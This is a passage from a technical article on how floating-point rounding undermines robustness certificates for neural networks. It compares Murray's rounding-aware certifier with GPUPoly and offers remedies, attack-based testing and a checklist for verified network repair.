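Most of these networks lose little when the certificate covers the deployed arithmetic. The CIFAR-10 network loses more because its inputs are longer vectors relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the room for them shrinks as ε does. The length plus ε is 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on 62-class EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses only 1.16 percentage points.

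The certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found. It certified nothing on the three altered networks at the standard ε. It also certified nothing in half precision on any network, so the method doesn't yet help with the formats where rounding is worst.

### The comparison with ERAN

ERAN, the verifier that SpecRepair calls, includes GPUPoly, an analysis that runs on graphics processors and accounts for rounding in the network. GPUPoly's standard single-precision version proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks because its own calculations were also in single precision and their rounding errors built up.

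Murray therefore modified GPUPoly to calculate in double precision while allowing for single-precision rounding in the network's multiplications. He left out part of the error from additions, so the modified version isn't fully sound and its results are, if anything, too good. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool also certifies:

| Network | Murray, no rounding | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, no rounding | GPUPoly, modified | GPUPoly, standard single precision |
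|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly loses more because it adds a rounding allowance to every product in a long chain of calculations, and these allowances compound. Murray adds only one, to the final lead. His certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that took seconds to minutes for each network. The modified GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a much more powerful graphics processor.

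GPUPoly had an advantage in the comparison, since it had to cover only a box inside Murray's Euclidean ball. Murray's method also had one, because all five networks had been trained in a way that suits Lipschitz certification. The results therefore don't show that his method would win on a network from an ordinary repair loop. His theory is formally verified, but the Python program that applies it is not.

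The Lipschitz part is also poorly suited to many repair specifications. The ACAS Xu property φ₂ covers a large region, and a single Lipschitz constant would probably be far too loose for it. But the rounding part doesn't depend on how one proves the rest. If another verifier proves that the real-valued lead is greater than E₂ throughout the region, the deployed network's lead is positive there. This follows from Murray's theory, although he tested only the Lipschitz version.

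### What the other remedies cover

| Remedy | Rounding it covers | What one must know about the deployment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin above a rounding bound | The network's, but not the verifier's | Number format and rounding mode | Lost certificates where the margin is small |
| Bounds with outward rounding | Both, under the conditions in the next column | Number format and a fixed order of operations | More memory and computation, looser bounds |
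| Exact arithmetic in the verifier | The verifier's only | Nothing, but the network's rounding stays uncovered | Very slow |
| Mixed-integer or software verification that models rounding | Both, if the model matches the program | The program's exact operations | Works only on small networks so far |
| Integer or fixed-point network | Makes the network's arithmetic exact or easy to bound | Number ranges and rounding rules | A different network, which needs new training and a new proof |

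Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), who built the image classifiers with detector neurons, also prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* when *outward rounding* (rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up) covers the deployed output. The deployed program must always add in the same order, and the verifier must use the same order, number format and rounding rules as the program.

GPUPoly is meant to cover every order in which the terms of a sum can be added. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which introduced it, describes widening each term to the next representable number, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. But Szász and colleagues prove that this kind of widening does not cover every order.

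Their Order3 test shows why a bound computed for one order of addition can miss the result of another. In single precision, it adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, which gives 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the result is 0. Widening each term by one step and adding in the first order gives a range of about 508 to 517, which doesn't contain 0. The standard error model allows for an error of about 1,026, because each of the 514 terms may go through 513 additions. It therefore covers both results, but the bound is very loose.

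A fixed order of additions is hard to guarantee on graphics processors. *TAO* (2025), which proposes checking a network's computations up to a tolerance, cites libraries that make results reproducible but says they are substantially slower and require substantial engineering work. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a given system adds numbers. A small network may be easier to run on a single processor thread with simple code.

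*Exact arithmetic* removes rounding errors only from the verifier, so a certifier that computes exactly can still issue false certificates, as Murray found. Jia and Rinard add that an exact mixed-integer solver would need exact bounds on the neurons, and they doubt that it would be fast enough. A solver that rounds conservatively should be more practical. Murray gives an indication of the difference in speed. Calculating how much the CIFAR-10 network's layers can stretch a vector took tens of hours in exact fractions and 19.5 seconds in double precision with a bound on the error.

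Some verifiers model the rounding. FMIPVerify does this with mixed-integer programming, but according to Murray, its tests used images of only 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of his. Another approach translates the network into C, which fixes the order of operations, and gives the code to a general software verifier. The compiler must then preserve that order.

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 such programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the verifiers gave the right answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. More than a fifth of their definite answers were therefore wrong, which is far too many for a final check. Giving the verifiers explicit code for functions such as tanh hardly improved the results.

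Their translation also gives a rough idea of how often the arithmetic changes an answer. They reran the known counterexamples for two groups of small networks from the verifier competition on the C code. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples worked. A repair loop that retrained on those counterexamples would have been correcting violations that the C program didn't have.

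*Integer networks* avoid the problem at its source, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order. Suppose the inputs to f are whole hundredths, and let X = 100x. With w = 19, the network becomes

100f = 20 − 19[ReLU(X − 60) − 2ReLU(X − 61) + ReLU(X − 62)].

This is 1 at X = 61 and 20 at every other whole number from 0 to 100. No partial sum can exceed 2,984 in absolute value, so 16-bit integers are enough. The calculation would overflow in 8-bit integers.

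Jia and Rinard describe a related method for programs that still calculate in floating point. If every activation is a multiple of one step and every weight a multiple of another, each exact sum is a multiple of the two steps' product. As long as the rounding error is less than half that product, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. Coarse steps can hurt accuracy or break the property, so the loop should use them during retraining instead of converting the network afterwards. Jia and Rinard also note that there had been much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

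### Attacks on the deployed build

Running an attack on the deployed build, meaning the exact program and hardware that will run the network, tests the network under its real arithmetic, so there is no need to model that arithmetic. The attack can therefore refute a certificate that depends on a wrong assumption about the order of additions or the number format, but it can't confirm that a certificate is correct.

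The attack has to run the network as it will run in use, including the number of inputs it processes at once. Szász and colleagues tested one of their altered classifiers in PyTorch on a graphics processor. The classifier got nearly every test image wrong when they ran one image at a time but kept its normal accuracy when they ran ten together. A team that tested only in batches of ten would have missed the fault.

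Some deployed builds don't provide gradients. One way to attack them may be to follow Murray's search, which ran PGD on a double-precision copy of the network, rounded each point to an input that could occur in use, and classified that input with the single-precision version. Good starting points are the input where the verifier found the smallest margin and the old counterexamples from the retraining loop. Small random changes to these inputs, like the ones Jia and Rinard used, help find violations caused only by rounding.

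### A checklist for the final rounds

1. Choose the number format, software, hardware and batch size before the last rounds of retraining. Check the less obvious settings too. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, and Murray found no supported way to turn this off. His theory can allow for it with slightly larger constants.
2. Compute a rounding bound E for each property over its whole input set, using the weights as the deployed program stores them. If E is very large, look for large weights that cancel each other. They may be a sign of tampering.
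3. Retrain with the penalty max(0, c − s), where c is several times E. The value of 0.0001 that Boetius and colleagues used would be about eight times the single-precision bound on f. Recompute E afterwards, because the weights have changed.
4. Ask the verifier to prove s ≥ E instead of s ≥ 0, with a little added to E for safety. Use a verifier that allows for its own rounding.
5. If the proof fails, split the input set and compute E for each piece, or measure the error against a double-precision run as Murray does. If this doesn't help, retrain with a larger c or deploy in a more precise format. Check accuracy again after any retraining, since a larger margin can cost some.
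6. Attack the deployed build. A violation there means that the proof, the rounding bound or an assumption about the deployment is wrong. Find out which before retraining.
7. Repeat the comparison after any update to the software or hardware. If the weights and the number format stay the same and the new program still meets the assumptions behind E, the old proof remains valid. A faster convolution algorithm such as Winograd may not meet them.

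The certificate should state these assumptions, as Jia and Rinard recommend for verifiers that allow for rounding. For f with w = 19, it could read:

> For every single-precision number x from 0 to 1, the network in the file with this checksum returns at least 0.00998. This holds if the program runs in single precision, computes the layers one after another and rounds every operation to nearest. The additions may happen in any order.

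If nobody has computed a rounding bound, the certificate should make the smaller claim:

> The real-valued model of the network in the file with this checksum satisfies f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1. This certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed program.
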